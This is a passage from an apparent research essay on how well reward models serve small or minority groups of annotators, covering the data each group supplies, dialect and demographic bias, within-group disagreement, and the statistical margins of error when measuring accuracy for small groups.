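These rankings are weak evidence about the effect of the number of comparisons. Elle measured the models' agreement with each group's opinions and did not test how accurately they predicted each group's choices between responses. Three of the seven models also come from the same project, OpenAssistant, which may explain some of the similarity between their rankings.

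The measure can give a reward model a higher score on groups whose members disagree. Suppose a model has learned nothing about two groups and gives the same reward to all four ordered answers to a question. It would score 0.97 against a group whose answers split 30, 20, 20 and 30%, but only 0.65 against one whose answers split 70, 20, 5 and 5%.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models work as well for African American Language as for White Mainstream English. They used hand-written rules to translate the prompts and responses of 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, into African American Language. Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 4 points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

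Mire and colleagues used a dialect classifier to show that African American Language is rare in the public datasets used to train these models, which they call a plausible but partial explanation for the drop in accuracy. Among the 13 models with public training data, those whose data had higher classifier scores tended to have slightly smaller drops. But the correlation is only about −0.3, and all the scores lie between 0.05 and 0.08, so this could easily be chance.

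The test also changes the dialect of the text but not the people whose preferences the model should predict. Each translated pair keeps its original label, on the assumption that translation does not change which response is better. Some of the drop may come from awkward wording, since African American Language speakers rated the translations as only moderately natural in earlier tests. When Mire and colleagues compared rewards for human-written texts in the two dialects, some models gave higher rewards to one dialect and some to the other.

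A gap between groups can have causes other than a shortage of comparisons. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) audited reward models for images and found that scores changed with the race and gender of the people pictured. One of these models, CLIP, generally ranked pictures of Black people last, even though it was trained on images and their captions rather than on preference comparisons. A lack of comparisons therefore did not cause its bias, although more comparisons from an underrepresented group might help correct such a bias.

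Disagreement within a group also creates gaps in accuracy. If a minority splits 57 to 43 and a majority 73 to 27, as in the earlier example, an audit would find a 16-point gap even if both reward models were perfect. Pooling error can add to the gap. To show that a shortage of comparisons causes the gap, a developer would have to change the number of comparisons and see whether the gap changes.

### How many comparisons real groups supply

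Few datasets let researchers count comparisons by group. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that one of the most widely used, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, has no demographic labels. The table shows three datasets that identify individual annotators. The figures come from Kirk and colleagues and Elle for PRISM, from Zhang and colleagues for their Community Alignment dataset, and from Shashidhar and colleagues for the training part of OpenAI's Reddit summaries.

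| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons or other rated items | Average per annotator | What 1% of annotators would supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 15 people, about 270 items |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,000 | 65 | 36 people, about 2,300 comparisons |
| Reddit summaries | 53 | 92,900 | 1,750 | Less than one person |

Counting comparisons can greatly overstate how much data a group provides. In the Reddit dataset, two annotators would supply about 3,500 comparisons, but with the within-person correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, these would be equivalent to fewer than 20 independent ones. By the same calculation, the 1% group would have the equivalent of about 100 independent items in PRISM and about 320 independent comparisons in Community Alignment. In the earlier example, a separate reward model with 20 relevant directions needed about 320 comparisons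 to beat a pooled one, so Community Alignment would be just large enough and PRISM would be too small.

Whole countries can supply far more data. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another international dataset, reports that Community Alignment has 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil, counting only prompts that users wrote themselves. The new dataset has about 18,000 rows for each of the two countries. *PLURAL* describes PRISM, which has an average of 20 participants per country of birth, as too small for training country-specific models.

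Community Alignment is large enough for a direct test with real people. A researcher could draw random subsets of 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 of the Brazilian rows, fit a reward model to each, and measure its accuracy on the judgements of other Brazilian annotators. Comparing models trained on the same number of rows from ten people and from several hundred would show how much the number of annotators matters. Since the group and its preferences stay the same, any consistent change in accuracy would come from the amount or variety of its data.

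### Differences within groups

More data from a group is of limited help if its members disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws on women's bodies. The men all chose the second or third point on a five-point scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the third point and one found it very offensive. Both groups have the same average rating, but it describes the men much better than the women.

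Eight people are too few to establish a difference between men and women, but larger studies also support the finding about individuals. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work in which people's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgements better than demographic labels did. In their own tests of 23 open language models, adding a demographic profile to the prompt moved predictions closer to the ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, but only in models trained to follow instructions. Developers who use such models to imitate missing annotators could therefore make reward models even less accurate for minority groups.

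Within-group variation adds a fixed amount to the error for each person. Suppose members' weight vectors vary around the group's average, with an average squared distance of τ². In the simplified setting with d independent features, the expected squared error for a random member is

$$\frac{4d}{N_u}+\tau^2$$

Collecting more comparisons reduces only the sampling error. A developer can reduce τ² by splitting the group into smaller groups with more similar members, but each smaller group then has fewer comparisons. Splitting a group into two equal halves doubles the sampling error, so it helps only if τ² falls by more than 4d/N<sub>u</sub>. With 100 features and 1,600 comparisons, τ² would have to fall by more than 0.25, which requires the halves' average weight vectors to be more than 1 apart. That is twice the distance between the majority and minority in the earlier pooling example.

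Combining demographic characteristics makes groups shrink quickly. The offensiveness dataset that Occhipinti and colleagues used has 12,489 ratings from 251 annotators. The table shows the average group size if the annotators were spread evenly across the categories.

| Groups defined by | Number of groups | Annotators per group | Ratings per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 126 | 6,245 |
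| Gender and race | 6 | 42 | 2,082 |
| Gender, race and education | 18 | 14 | 694 |
| Gender, race, education and age | 144 | 1.7 | 87 |

Real annotators are spread unevenly, so the smallest groups have fewer people than an even split would give them, and many combinations of all four characteristics may be empty. Occhipinti and colleagues stopped at combinations of two characteristics because narrower groups had too few annotators. People who belong to several small groups are therefore especially likely to be unrepresented in the data, or represented by only one or two annotators.

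Grouping people by their choices avoids demographic labels, but the groups it finds may not be real. Shashidhar and colleagues learned a list of eight numbers for each of 21 annotators and looked for groups by comparing the lists. The most similar pair they report has a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. Among 21 random lists of that length, about one pair would be at least that similar. With 40 annotators and 16 numbers each, their highest value is 0.68, which about one pair would also reach by chance, so these similarities are not evidence that the annotators form distinct groups.

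### Measuring accuracy for a small group

Estimating how well a reward model serves a group also takes comparisons from that group. Suppose a model predicts 65 of 100 held-out judgements correctly. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65\times0.35}{100}}\approx0.093$$

or about 9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 74%. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 970 comparisons. If the 100 judgements came from five annotators who made 20 each, and the within-person correlation were 0.1, the margin would grow to about 16 points.

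Holding out comparisons for testing leaves fewer for training. If 20 of a group's 100 comparisons are held out, the margin of error is 21 points. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains and tests on different parts of the data, allows all 100 to serve as test cases, but the margin is still at least about 9 points because the group has made only 100 judgements.

Testing many small groups makes large gaps in measured accuracy likely even when the model is equally accurate for all of them. If a model's true accuracy is 65% for each of 20 groups, and each group has 100 held-out comparisons, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 56% on average and the highest about 74%. A developer who then collected more data for the lowest-scoring group might see its accuracy improve only because the first measurement was low by chance.

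Some measures of agreement are both imprecise for small groups and biased against them. Occhipinti and colleagues compare a model's predicted distribution of ratings with the ratings that a group actually gave each text. Suppose a group's ratings are evenly spread over five points, and the model predicts this exactly. On their scale from 0 to 1, the model would score 0.81 on average if four members rated each text, but only 0.60 if one did. That difference of 0.21 is more than twice the average gap of 0.089 by which their base models, which have no instruction training, matched White annotators better than Black annotators. The researchers therefore checked their group comparisons using reference data with matched numbers of ratings per text, and using a measure that does not depend on how spread out the ratings are.

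In the running example, the minority's choices are so noisy that its exact reward function predicts only 58% of them, so 100 held-out comparisons would not reliably distinguish a perfect reward model from a coin toss. If a reward model got the sign of the sentiment weight wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than 2 points, because only 5% of the comparisons test sentiment. If half of them did, the same mistake would reduce accuracy from 62% to 45%, and a developer could probably detect that drop with 100 comparisons.
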